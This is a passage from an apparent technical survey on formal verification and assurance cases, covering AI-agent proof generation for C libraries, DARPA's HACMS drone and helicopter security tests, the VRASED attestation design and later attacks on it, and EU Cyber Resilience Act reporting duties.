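This process starts when a file changes, so developers would have to add a defeater themselves after a discovery such as the attack on HAWK. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI systems, considers threats discovered after release. It proposes a way to rank open defeaters so that developers can investigate the most significant first.

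### Is there evidence that formal arguments help?

Graydon surveyed twenty papers from 1992 to 2014 that proposed formalising assurance arguments or similar ones. Six claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in an argument. None of the six gave substantial evidence of this, or even that the problem it would solve was common. Graydon credits only Rushby with acknowledging that the benefit was a hypothesis that still needed testing.

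A checker can find formal fallacies, which are mistakes in the form of an argument. An example is "if the motor jams, the alarm sounds; the alarm sounded; so the motor jammed". It cannot rule out informal fallacies, which depend on meaning. Graydon shows this with a short logic program about a fictional bank:

- Banks are next to rivers.
- The Desert Bank is a bank.
- Therefore the Desert Bank is next to a river.

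The program accepts the conclusion because one symbol stands for two kinds of bank. The pump's formal argument would contain the same error if one symbol stood for both the hour between resets of `total` and any period of sixty minutes.

Rushby cited Greenwell's review in support of mechanical checking, but the review is weak evidence for it. Graydon counts 45 fallacies in the three safety cases reviewed, including 16 uses of the wrong reasons, 10 of ambiguous language and 5 omissions of key evidence. None of the seven kinds of fallacy was strictly formal. Authors who had to write their premises in logic might have noticed some of these mistakes, but they could also have written the mistakes into the rules, where a mechanical checker would not detect them. Graydon's example is a rule that a program meets its deadlines if it has passed code review and unit tests.

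People therefore still have to review the formal part of a case. For example, an engineer may have measured a program's running time assuming that nothing interrupts it. Whether this matters depends on how the argument uses the measurement, so a reviewer who sees only the evidence could miss the problem.

Formal logic also reduces the number of people who can do this reviewing. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors use assurance cases too, often years after the original developers have left, and many of these readers never learned to read logic. Graydon warns that formalisation could make systems less safe if readers' misunderstandings cause more errors than the checker prevents. CLARISSA reduces this problem by keeping the diagram and its plain-language claims beside the logic, but the people writing the case then have to make sure the two agree.

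Graydon proposed an experiment in which some volunteers would look only for informal fallacies and others for both formal and informal ones, to measure how much time a checker could save and how many formal fallacies people miss. Another would compare how quickly and how well people from different professions understand the formal and informal versions of an argument. Murugesan and colleagues report "positive feedback" from people who wrote and evaluated cases for aircraft and nuclear reactors, but they don't report any such measurements.

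### Accord: assurance cases for C libraries

The case for formality is stronger when the claim is about code, which is already written in a formal language. Accord uses AI agents to build assurance cases that C libraries meet their requirements. The agents write a contract for each function, and Rocq checks the proofs. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small library for lists of numbers to explain why proving each function separately is not enough.

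The library can create a list, add a number at the front, remove a number, report the list's length and delete the list. The length function counts in a 32-bit number with a maximum of 2,147,483,647, so its precondition limits the list to that length. The agents' first contract for adding a number stated only that *some* list would exist afterwards, which was true, and Rocq accepted the proof.

Suppose a program creates a list, adds 1, adds 2, removes 1 and asks for the length. The real length is 1, but the contracts allow the list to have three billion entries after the first addition, so nobody can prove that the call to the length function is safe. The remedy is to strengthen the contract for addition, so that adding a number gives the old list with that number in front, and to change the contract for removal in a similar way. Under the new contracts, the length must go from 0 to 1, then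 to 2 and back to 1, so the proof succeeds.

A library often comes without a program that uses it, so this kind of gap can go unnoticed. Accord's agents therefore write an interface protocol, which specifies the calls allowed in each state and what each call leaves behind, and prove that the contracts support it. This proof implies that, under the stated assumptions, library calls cause no memory errors in any program that follows the protocol and makes one call at a time. A protocol that forbade every call would trivially meet this guarantee, so the agents must also construct an allowed sequence of calls that uses every function.

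Li and colleagues applied Accord to seven cases, including hashing and encryption code from openHiTLS, an industrial library. They proved that all 259 functions use memory safely. Only two cases, a search tree and a signature scheme, also have proofs that the code computes the right results, and the signature scheme's proof depends on further assumptions. The proofs contain about 500,000 lines for 6,600 lines of C and took up to 2,700 hours of machine time. Accord proved all 25 functions in one hashing module, while a general coding agent using the same AI model proved 11, or 19 when given a persistent goal.

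Human reviewers decided whether the contracts and protocols matched the requirements. This took an estimated 0.17 to 8 hours per case, and about 26 hours in total. The reviewers' experience varied, and the researchers acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed omissions. Like the surveyed papers, the study did not compare these reviewers with others who had only an informal argument.

Their review did uncover a serious fault in openHiTLS's code for another signature scheme, SLH-DSA, which was not one of the seven cases. One function stores a buffer of random bytes, and another selects the algorithm, which determines how many bytes the buffer needs. Accord had produced a contract that required programs to select the algorithm first. A reviewer who examined this requirement found that the code did not enforce it. Before any selection, the required length was zero, so a program could store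 an empty buffer. If the program then selected an algorithm that needed 16 bytes, the library would read 16 bytes from the empty buffer.

The contract excluded this sequence of calls, so a proof based on the contract could have succeeded while the fault remained. openHiTLS's developers fixed the fault in August 2026.

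## DARPA's hack-resistant drone and helicopter

Few of the researchers who proposed formal assurance arguments tested whether real systems became safer. DARPA ran such a test for security in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which lasted from 2012 to 2017. Researchers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and much of the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. They verified some parts and isolated the rest. DARPA hired a team of professional attackers to try to take over both aircraft before and after the changes.

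### The attacks

The attackers came from Draper Laboratory, Oxford University and the security company AIS. They had the source code and all the design documents. At first they could attack only by radio, because DARPA was most worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once. Everyone assumed the hardware was correct.

| Aircraft | What the attackers had | Result |
|---|---|---|
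| Original quadcopter | Six weeks, source code and documents | They took control of it in flight |
| Original Little Bird | The same | They broke in within an hour and could have crashed or diverted it |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, first phase | Six weeks, remote access | They did not break in |
| Both aircraft, second phase | Six weeks, remote access, then full control of a Linux system on board | They destroyed the camera application but could not affect the flight |
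| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter flew its course |

Fisher and colleagues, who include the programme's managers, describe how attackers connected to the original quadcopter in the air, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attackers got into the original Little Bird through configuration and memory faults in third-party components. By 2017 DARPA was confident enough to allow attacks on the helicopter with people aboard, who noticed no difference in how it handled.

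Other things besides formal proof changed between the tests. The quadcopter's original radio link had no encryption, so ordinary authentication would have stopped that hijacking without any formal methods. The attackers also told the researchers what they had found after each phase. The second phase was a better test of verification because the attackers started inside the aircraft's mission computer with administrator rights. The verified seL4 kernel kept them from reaching anything outside their Linux system.

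On 6 August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to try to hack it. Visitors could alter the camera software however they liked, and the ground operators could restart it remotely. Nobody reached the flight controls. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* calls the software "unhackable", but it does not report how many people tried or for how long. Professionals had already failed to reach the flight controls in six weeks, and the DEF CON result adds little to that evidence.

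### What the attackers still found

In August 2017 Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, the avionics company that led the aircraft team, announced proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker" (Aviation Today, *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack*, 2017). A month later *The Fracture Project* (2017), the final report from the attackers at Draper Laboratory, credited the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but stated that vulnerabilities remained.

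Some weaknesses came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft left its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside. A ground vehicle in the same programme could be driven into obstacles because its software poorly modelled how quickly it could slow down. Other weaknesses were in radio communications, most of which DARPA had ruled out of scope early on. The attackers also found that non-experts misunderstood what the tools guaranteed and built insecure systems with them.

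Cofer and colleagues quote a different conclusion from the attackers, that nobody found memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the final, formally verified components. The two accounts are compatible because the proofs excluded those faults, and most of the remaining ones concerned things that nobody had specified or tried to prove. Cofer's claim in August was too broad. The statement in DARPA's *HACMS* that nobody has hacked the system to this day is also too broad, unless "hacked" means only breaking through the isolation or taking over the flight controls.

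### Arguing that the whole vehicle is secure

The researchers could not verify everything on board, least of all Linux. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, set out an argument that does not require it:

1. Every component starts with exactly the permissions that the design gives it.
2. The kernel and the few other trusted components work correctly.
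3. With those permissions, the untrusted components cannot violate the security property, whatever they do.

In the third step, engineers assume the untrusted software is malicious. They don't need to read its code, because the kernel enforces the permissions.

The quadcopter's mission computer had roughly this layout:

```
ground station <-> radio <-> crypto <-> link to flight computer
                               ^
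                               |
                               v
                  Linux (camera and Wi-Fi)
```

The crypto component holds the keys and forwards only authenticated commands to the flight computer. Linux can send the crypto component messages, such as pictures for the ground station, but cannot read its memory. An attacker who controls Linux therefore cannot steal the keys or reach the flight computer directly. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account of the project by its participants, derives four properties from this layout, including that untrusted software cannot influence the flight. The article assumes that the crypto component behaves correctly, and all four properties depend on this assumption.

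The first step is hard because the running system contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong setting could open a path that is not in the diagram. A tool called CAmkES generated the settings from a description of the components, along with Isabelle proofs that the settings matched the description. Trusted Build, the broader tool that assembled the aircraft's software, was mostly unverified. So was VxWorks, the commercial operating system on the Little Bird's flight computer. The team accepted VxWorks because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world.

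The argument also has deliberate limits. An authorised operator can order the aircraft to crash, so a thief with the operator's credentials can too. Jamming the radio can always stop commands from arriving, so the requirements could specify only what the aircraft does when it loses contact, such as following a set procedure.

### Contracts between components

The engineers described each aircraft in AADL, a standard language for the architecture of embedded systems. An AADL model lists the processors, memory, software components and connections, but leaves out the code inside each component. The quadcopter's software had over 50,000 lines of C, and its AADL model had more than 7,000 lines.

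A tool called AGREE adds a contract to each component in the model. Each contract has an assumption and a guarantee, both of which can refer to earlier events. AGREE then checks that each component's guarantee satisfies the assumptions of the components that receive its output, and that the components' guarantees together imply the guarantee of the whole system.

Suppose a drone must stay within 1,000 metres of its launch point (the numbers here are invented). A geofence monitor passes acceptable waypoints to a waypoint manager, which turns them into steering targets. Let *w* and *t* be the distances of the waypoint and the target from the launch point. The manager rounds off corners, so *t* can exceed *w* by up to 20 metres.

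| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence monitor | none | *w* ≤ 1,000 |
| Waypoint manager | *w* ≤ 1,000 | *t* ≤ *w* + 20 |
| Whole system | none | *t* ≤ 1,000 |

The first check succeeds because the monitor guarantees exactly what the manager assumes. The second fails, and AGREE can return the counterexample *w* = 1,000 and *t* = 1,020. Even if every component kept its contract, the drone could still receive a target outside the fence. If the engineers change the monitor's guarantee to *w* ≤ 980, the manager's assumption still holds, and *t* ≤ *w* + 20 ≤ 1,000.

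AGREE uses *k*-induction to check properties that must hold at every moment. It checks that a property holds for the first *k* steps, and that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. Cofer and colleagues used AGREE on the Little Bird to check the rules for sharing control among several ground stations, so that the helicopter would not act on a command from a station without the authority to give it.

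AGREE does not examine the code, so engineers have to show by other means, such as model checking or tests, that each lowest-level component satisfies its contract. The example's contract limits only where the drone is told to go, so a strong wind could still push it over the fence. Draper Laboratory does not explain how the real geofence violation happened, but it classifies the problem as a weakness in the specification.

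### Resolute: an argument that follows the design

AGREE suits behaviour that engineers can write as a contract, but much of the assurance case for the aircraft rested on other evidence, such as the choice of operating system or the route that messages take. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) presents a language for writing assurance arguments. Each claim has logical rules for establishing it, and a program applies these rules to the AADL model.

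One claim was that the quadcopter's motor controller receives only messages that have passed through the component Decrypt. In simplified form, its rules are:

```
only_decrypted(x) if
    for every connection c into x:
        c carries sensor data  or  safe(c)

safe(c) if
    nothing can alter messages on c  and
    (c comes from Decrypt  or
     c comes from some y with only_decrypted(y))
```

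The rules require three kinds of evidence: a list of connections (which the model supplies), a reason to believe that some connections carry only sensor readings, and a reason to believe that nothing can tamper with the others. Resolute starts at the motor controller and works backwards. The controller's messages come from the navigation component, which receives sensor data and commands. The commands come from the telemetry component, which receives them from Decrypt. Every path ends in acceptable evidence, so the claim succeeds, and Resolute prints the steps as an assurance case in plain sentences.

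Suppose a designer adds a radio-control component so that a safety controller can send commands without going through Decrypt. The navigation component then has a new incoming connection that carries neither sensor data nor decrypted messages, so its claim and the motor controller's both fail. Gacek and colleagues produced this failure by changing the model but not the rules. Someone who had drawn the argument by hand would have had to remember to revise it.

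The simple rules could not handle the first real model the researchers tried because it had loops, in which two components send each other messages. The researchers replaced those rules with ones that collect every component a message can reach before it passes through Decrypt, then check that the motor controller is not among those components.

A claim can succeed in Resolute and still be false of the real system if the model or the rules are wrong. The simplified rules above accept any component with no incoming connections, so if the designer forgot to draw the radio link, Resolute would miss the bypass. Another rule in the paper treats a process's memory as protected if the model names seL4 as its operating system. Resolute checks only the name, not whether the kernel is a verified version. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that Resolute cannot judge whether a rule is valid, and that experts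 still have to review the assurance case.

*ACCESS* (2024), a paper on a competing approach, adds that Resolute works on the architecture rather than the implementation, which would have too many states. It also questions whether architectural data are enough for safety claims, which depend on things such as hazard models.

### From HACMS to BriefCASE

In HACMS, researchers had to work out for themselves which protections a vehicle needed. DARPA's next programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE), aimed to give engineers tools to identify these protections before they built the system. Many security requirements take the form "the drone shall not obey an unauthorised command". DARPA's *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* describes such requirements as untestable, because tests can only sample the possible commands.

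*Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the resulting tools, called BriefCASE, on a surveillance drone. The drone's mission computer initially had four software components: a radio, a flight planner, a waypoint manager and a link to the flight computer. Analysis tools identified the ground station and the flight planner as the main sources of attack, which led to seven new security requirements. Engineers can reject a suggested requirement but must record why.

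They then picked remedies from a menu, and BriefCASE changed the AADL model to match. It inserted filters that block badly formed messages, a geofence monitor, and a check that the ground station's software is trustworthy. It moved the old planner, unmodified, into a Linux virtual machine on seL4. With each change, BriefCASE also added the new component's contract, if it had one, and updated the Resolute argument.

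BriefCASE can also prove that the code of some components, such as filters, meets its contract, which AGREE does not do. Its SPLAT tool generates the code from the contract and proves that the two have the same meaning, down to the machine code. The code is in CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. CakeML programs sometimes pause to reclaim unused memory, so Cofer and colleagues advise caution where timing must be strictly predictable.

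### PROVERS and language models

DARPA's current programme, PROVERS, is meant to let ordinary software developers produce and maintain verified systems. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) describes the project of a team led by Collins Aerospace, formerly Rockwell Collins. In an early demonstration, INSPECTA's *Mission System Demo on seL4*, the team ran existing drone-coordination software unmodified in a virtual machine on seL4, and it completed a simulated surveillance mission with several drones. The US Air Force also planned to try formal methods on its Reaper drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*.

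By 2026 Collins Aerospace was using language models to write some of what its tools verify. In *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering*, Tahat, Hardin and colleagues (2026) call it "folly" to generate large amounts of code that no developer understands. They have the model write contracts that people can inspect, and automatically verify the code against those contracts.

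Their test case is the controller of an infant incubator, whose requirements fill 37 pages of English, tables and figures. An OpenAI coding model first worked for more than half an hour and could not finish one contract. The researchers then gave it reusable translation rules drawn from contracts that had already passed verification. One rule turns "if A, then the output shall be B" into an assumption and a guarantee. Another covers requirements that something "shall not be changed". For example, the heater should stay as it was when the incubator is within its desired temperature range, so the contract has to store the last command.

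The system produced more than 40 contracts with these rules. In a second experiment, it repaired about 17 type errors in the controller's code, and the code passed every verification check in under 20 minutes. The rules may not fully explain these results, because the recorded demonstrations with and without them used different versions of the OpenAI model.

Verification cannot catch a misread requirement if the contract and the code contain the same mistake, such as an overlooked "not" in a requirement about the heater. A person still has to compare the contracts with the English requirements.

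### What aviation certification accepts

Makers of civil aircraft also have to satisfy regulators, who usually expect them to follow DO-178C. Its supplement DO-333, published with it in 2011, explains when formal methods can count towards certification. A proof can replace a review or some kinds of test if the notation has a precise meaning, the method is sound (it never reports a property as true when it might be false), and engineers justify every assumption.

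The geofence monitor's developers would normally test it with ordinary and abnormal waypoints to show that the code meets its detailed requirements. Under DO-333, they could instead prove this for every waypoint. If the proof covered the source code, they would also have to show that the compiler preserved the property, or else analyse the machine code.

DO-178C also uses tests to look for code that nobody has exercised. At the strictest level, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "raise an alert if the waypoint is outside the fence or the planner has stopped responding", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only the first true, and one with only the second true. A proof runs no code, so it cannot produce this coverage. DO-333 instead requires evidence that the requirements are complete, that the proof covers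 each of them fully, and that the program contains no unintended data flows or surplus code. Some of this evidence is difficult to produce for a neural network, because its individual parameters do not correspond to separate requirements.

Engineers must run some tests on the actual flight computer, however much they have proved. Potts and colleagues, whose companies and institutes develop verified kernels, argued in 2014 that certifiers should do more to drop tests that a proof makes redundant, but agreed that tests are still needed to check the proof's assumptions. For the invented drone, a proof that every steering target is inside the fence would not account for wind, but a test flight on a gusty day could show the drone drifting over the fence.

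## Small connected devices: memory isolation and proof of what software is running

The two aircraft in DARPA's programme carried mission computers that could run seL4 alongside Linux. Many connected sensors and meters have far less memory and run on microcontrollers, cheap chips that hold both the processor and its memory. A common example, the Texas Instruments MSP430, can address about 64 kilobytes. It usually runs one program without an operating system, and it has no memory management unit, the hardware that larger computers use to give each program its own memory. *Tock* (2026), a paper on an operating system for microcontrollers, reports that in most production systems every component has unrestricted access to the whole memory. A bug in the radio code can therefore expose everything else in memory.

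Makers could lock the program in read-only memory, but then they could not fix the software on a device that spends years inside a vehicle or on a customer's wall. Attackers can often physically reach the device and reprogram it through a cable. Better hardware is too expensive for many products, since a computer like the Raspberry Pi costs 100 to 1,000 times as much as one of the chips used in these devices. In 2016, attackers took over large numbers of cameras and video recorders and used the resulting "Mirai" network to flood websites with traffic.

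Small connected devices can't reliably keep malware out, so researchers have worked on ways to detect it. In remote attestation, a device proves to a distant party what software it holds. *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy et al., 2018) presents VRASED, the first attestation design whose hardware and software were both formally verified.

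### The challenge and the keyed hash

Suppose the makers of the invented insulin pump want to know whether a pump still contains the repaired dose check. With VRASED, they would do the following:

1. Their server sends the pump a random number, called the challenge.
2. The pump derives a one-time key from the challenge and its secret key *K*, then uses the one-time key to compute a keyed hash of its program memory.
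3. The pump returns the hash.
4. The server, which also has *K* and a copy of the correct program, computes the same hash and compares the two.

In symbols, the response is

HMAC( KDF(*K*, challenge), memory ),

where KDF derives the one-time key and HMAC is a standard keyed hash. HMAC reduces any amount of data to 32 bytes, which nobody can predict without the key. If one instruction in the pump's memory has changed, the response will almost certainly be wrong.

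Malware cannot replay an earlier response, because each challenge is different. It could keep a clean copy of the program on another computer and hash that instead, but only if it had *K*. The exchange is therefore secure only if the code that uses *K* keeps it from all the other software on the pump, even though they run on the same processor.

### A circuit that resets the chip

VRASED stores the key and the attestation code in read-only memory and adds a small circuit, the monitor, to the chip. The monitor reads seven signals from the processor, including the address of the current instruction, the memory address in use and whether an interrupt is happening. Its only output is a signal that resets the chip before the next instruction.

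The researchers wrote the monitor's rules in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. **G** *p* means that *p* holds at every step from now on, **X** *p* that it holds at the next step, and *p* **U** *q* that *p* holds until *q* does. The rule that protects the key is:

**G** [ *PC* ∉ *CR* ∧ *read* ∧ *D* ∈ *KR* → *reset* ]

*PC* is the address of the current instruction, *CR* is the region that holds the attestation code, *D* is the address being accessed, and *KR* is the region that holds the key. If any code other than the attestation code reads from the key's region, the chip resets. The reset clears the processor's registers, so malware cannot use what it read.

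Malware might instead jump into the middle of the attestation code and run only the instructions that suit it. Another rule prevents this:

**G** [ ¬*reset* ∧ *PC* ∉ *CR* ∧ **X**(*PC* ∈ *CR*) → **X**(*PC* = *CR*<sub>min</sub>) ∨ **X**(*reset*) ]

Whenever the processor enters the attestation code, it must do so at the first instruction, *CR*<sub>min</sub>, or the chip resets. A matching rule lets it leave only from the last instruction. The remaining rules deal with less obvious attacks:

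| Rule | Attack that it prevents |
|---|---|
| An interrupt during attestation forces a reset | Malware pauses the check and moves to memory that the hash has already covered |
| Only the attestation code may use its reserved working memory | Malware finds traces of the key there afterwards |
| The attestation code may write only to its working memory and the place for the result | Traces of the key end up in ordinary memory |
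| Hardware that accesses memory directly may not touch the key or the working memory, and must be idle during attestation | A compromised controller copies the key, or deletes malware halfway through the check |
| A reset lasts until the processor has cleared its registers | Part of the key survives the reset |

Malware can trigger a reset at any time, but it could already do that on an ordinary chip by crashing it. Resets are more likely to be a problem for honest programmers, because a program that doesn't switch off interrupts before a check may reset the device. VRASED includes a function that makes the necessary preparations for them.

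Writing the rules precisely exposed a flaw in SMART, an earlier attestation design. Switching off interrupts takes effect after a short delay, but SMART's designers had assumed it was immediate. An interrupt during that delay could reveal the key.

### Combining the hardware and software proofs

The monitor is simple enough for a model checker to verify. The part that guards the key has only two states, "run" and "reset". The researchers wrote the monitor in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and a program translated it for the model checker NuSMV. On a desktop computer, NuSMV verified in 0.28 seconds that the complete monitor follows all ten rules.

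De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues used HMAC code from the verified library HACL\* for the hash. HACL\*'s developers had proved that the code computes the right result, uses memory safely and never branches on a secret. They had stated these results in the proof language F\*, so De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues translated the correctness result into temporal logic by hand, and no tool checked the translation.

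A third tool, Spot, then checked that the pieces together imply a property called soundness: if the attestation code runs from start to finish, its result is the correct hash of the memory as it stood at the start. HACL\*'s proof guarantees this as long as there is no interrupt and the code, the key and the measured memory stay the same throughout. The code and key are in read-only memory, and an interrupt forces a reset. The measured memory cannot change either, for three reasons:

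- The processor cannot leave the attestation code early, so no other program runs.
- The attestation code writes only to its own areas, which do not overlap the measured memory.
- Hardware with direct memory access is idle.

Neither the hash proof nor the monitor's rules would be enough alone, because malware could rearrange memory while correct code was hashing it, and even a perfect monitor could guard code that computed the wrong hash.

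The second theorem, on security, assumes an attacker who controls all other software on the device and can run the attestation code as often as he likes. He wins if he answers a new challenge with a valid response for contents that the memory did not hold at the time of the check. The researchers used Spot to verify that other software cannot read the key or the attestation code's working memory. They then argued on paper, as in the computational proofs about Signal, that an attacker with a realistic chance of winning could also forge HMAC results.

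### What VRASED costs

The researchers built VRASED into an open-source version of the MSP430 and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. VRASED added 122 lookup tables (the blocks that such chips use for logic), a 6.6% increase, and 37 registers, a 5.4% increase. It also used 4.5 kilobytes of read-only memory and 2.3 kilobytes of working memory. Those 2.3 kilobytes are 3.5% of what the processor can address, but some MSP430 models have only 4 kilobytes of working memory.

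Sancus, a design that computes the hash entirely in hardware, is almost three times as fast but needs 12 times as many additional lookup tables and 22 times as many additional registers.

VRASED takes 0.45 seconds to measure 4 kilobytes of memory at 8 megahertz. The time grows with the amount of memory, so a 48-kilobyte program would take about five seconds. The device can do nothing else during that time, which could be dangerous if it has to react quickly. An attacker could also keep the device busy by sending it fake requests, so an optional, verified part of VRASED requires the server to authenticate each request.

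### What a correct response leaves open

A correct response shows that the expected program is in memory, but not that the program is free of faults. A pump with the original dose check would pass every test if the server's reference copy contained the same fault. A check of program memory also would not reveal that an intruder had overwritten `total`, which is in data memory and changes in normal use.

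VRASED's proof also excludes physical attacks, such as altering the circuit, causing faults in it or extracting the key by measuring the device's power use. The proof assumes that the processor follows its specification and that the compiler translates the hash code correctly. No verified compiler existed for the MSP430.

Even in a chip built for security, the assumption that the processor works correctly can be false. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) describes faults in a small processor with built-in memory protection. One was an overflow that affected the bounds check for every read and write.

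### Malware that leaves before the check

VRASED also does not show what software ran between checks. Malware in an electricity meter could falsify readings all month, then restore the original program when an attestation request arrived, and the meter would pass the check.

More frequent checks are not a practical remedy. Suppose the fastest malware needs a million processor cycles to arrive, do its work and leave. The device could then spend at most a million cycles on useful work between checks. Each check of 4 kilobytes takes 3.6 million cycles, which leaves less than

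1 / (1 + 3.6) = 22%

of the processor's time for the device's actual job. De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, use this calculation to argue for a different solution, called RATA. It adds a circuit that records the latest change to program memory in a place that no software can overwrite. Because deleting a program also changes memory, malware cannot remove itself without leaving a trace.

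One version of RATA records the time of the change, but many cheap chips have no reliable clock. The other version records the first challenge that arrives after the change. Suppose a meter receives a legitimate update just before challenge 17. The record becomes 17 and stays at 17 through challenges 18 and 19. If malware is installed and removed between challenges 19 and 20, the record becomes 20, and the electricity company knows that something changed after challenge 19. The company must authenticate its challenges and never repeat one, or an attacker could restore the record to 17.

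Both versions also update the record whenever the device restarts. This detects reprogramming by cable, which requires a restart, but a harmless restart changes the record in the same way.

The version without a clock uses 57 more lookup tables and 27 more registers than VRASED. If the record has not changed, the device can save time by hashing only the record's 32 bytes, which takes about a tenth as long as hashing 4 kilobytes.

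With many devices, malware can evade the checks by moving from one device to another. RATA lets the operator work out when all of them were clean at once. For example, if three meters last changed at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20, and the operator sent its requests at 10:00, 10:02 and 10:05, then all three had the right software from 9:20 to 10:00. In general, the period runs from the latest recorded change to the earliest request. If there is no such period, the operator cannot rule out malware that moves between devices.

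Other designs extend VRASED in different directions:

- *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019) adds proof that the software actually ran and produced a particular output. Having the right program in memory does not guarantee either.
- *CASU* (2022) uses VRASED's keyed hash to check an update before installing it, so that the device can refuse a forged one.
- *SMARM+* (2026) works on a method for devices that cannot stop for a whole check. The device hashes its memory in blocks, in a random order, and allows interrupts between blocks. Malware that moves around might escape one round by luck, but repeated rounds make this increasingly unlikely.

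None of these designs removes the assumption that the attacker leaves the hardware alone.

### Attacks on the proved designs

*Mind the Gap* (Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens, 2022) describes attacks that break properties other researchers had proved of VRASED and of a version of Sancus. The attacks range from exploiting simple programming errors to a new way of extracting information through direct memory access. The paper traces the problems to differences between the models and the implementations, attackers' abilities that the models left out, and errors in the reasoning. *Beyond the Surface* (Van Bulck, 2024) counts more than 16 mismatches or omissions across the two designs.

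Bognar and colleagues published patches but warn that these fix only the faults they found. Later designs that build on VRASED, including RATA, may have inherited some of those faults. These results weaken the case for VRASED considerably, because its monitor was tiny and its designers had verified it together with the software.

One way to find such mismatches is to derive a model from the system's actual behaviour. Busi, Focardi and Luccio (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, built a tool that runs many sequences of actions on Sancus, constructs a model from the responses and searches it for leaks. It rediscovered all but one of the known mismatches in Sancus and found two new ones. In the original model, every attacker could see when a protected program reset the chip, but in the implementation only an attacker who could use interrupts could time the reset, and the timing could reveal a secret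 choice the program had made. Because the tool can try only a sample of sequences, a clean result gives a probability of security, not a proof.

### The CERTIFY assurance case

Attestation lets an owner detect that something has gone wrong, and isolation can limit the damage. Some microcontrollers have a memory protection unit, which is simpler than the memory management unit of a larger computer and can block the running program from accessing chosen regions of memory. A separation kernel uses this hardware to keep programs apart and to control the messages between them. Tock combines such hardware with the Rust programming language, whose compiler prevents one kernel extension from accessing another's data.

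In 2026, Senni, Rollini and Federici published an assurance case for industrial devices with a separation kernel, as part of the European project CERTIFY. They argue that the project's architecture can be trusted to run sensitive software while protecting integrity and confidentiality. The case uses Goal Structuring Notation to connect the system's requirements to the architecture's security objectives, which cover starting the device, setting it up with its software and keys, and running it.

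The researchers added a symbol to the notation for an attacker's action, so that threats appear in the argument. For the invented pump, this might be "take over the radio software and overwrite `total`". The argument would pair that action with the claim that the kernel blocks the write, and a reviewer could see which attacks are unaddressed.

| | VRASED | CERTIFY |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | A valid response matches the memory at the time of the check | The architecture protects sensitive software |
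| Support | Model checking, verified hash code and a cryptographic proof | A structured argument for people to review |
| Assumptions | Correct processor and compiler, no physical attack | A separation kernel that isolates programs with memory protection hardware |
| Left out | Changes between checks, quality of the software | Implementation |

CERTIFY covers far more of a device's life than VRASED, but it proves much less. Much of its argument depends on isolation, which it assumes, and users would have to choose an implementation and supply evidence for it. BSI (2026), Germany's information-security agency, certified one separation kernel, L4Re, at level EAL 4+ of the Common Criteria, two levels below the first that requires formal methods. The hardware needs evidence as well. In *Intellectual Property Exposure*, Bognar, Magnus and colleagues (2024) found fundamental shortcomings in the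 memory protection of commercial MSP430 chips.

Usually no single company can supply all this evidence. In *Challenges of Safety Assurance for Industry 4.0*, Jaradat, Sljivo and colleagues propose that each supplier state the conditions under which its component's guarantees hold, and that the company assembling the system show that those conditions are met. A supplier of VRASED chips, for instance, would have to state that the guarantee fails if an attacker can open the case. Jaradat and colleagues also point out that rearranging a factory's devices can create hazards that no supplier considered, so people may have to repeat much of the hazard analysis each time.

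### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on the security of hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers will have to consider security when they plan, design, develop and maintain a product, and handle vulnerabilities after it is sold. According to Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel*, an independent body may need to assess some products that are important to security. Products that comply will carry the CE mark.

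The Act entered into force on 10 December 2024, but most of its requirements apply only from 11 December 2027. At the end of 2026, makers must meet only the reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026. They must report any severe security incident affecting a product and any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for the main notification.

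The reporting duties also apply to products already on the market, even if the maker no longer supports them. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the other requirements will apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. Many sensors now in use will therefore never have to meet the design requirements.

The Act does not require formal proof. A maker could offer a proof as evidence, but its weight will depend partly on the technical standards that support the Act. The draft standard for operating systems left out formal verification until June Andronick proposed her additions.

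Attestation could affect makers sooner, through the reporting duties. Makers must report attacks they know about but do not have to search their old products for others. A maker whose meters run RATA would learn of altered software that a competitor without attestation might never notice, and the maker might then have to report the attack.

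## Connected health care and smart homes: finding attacks by logic

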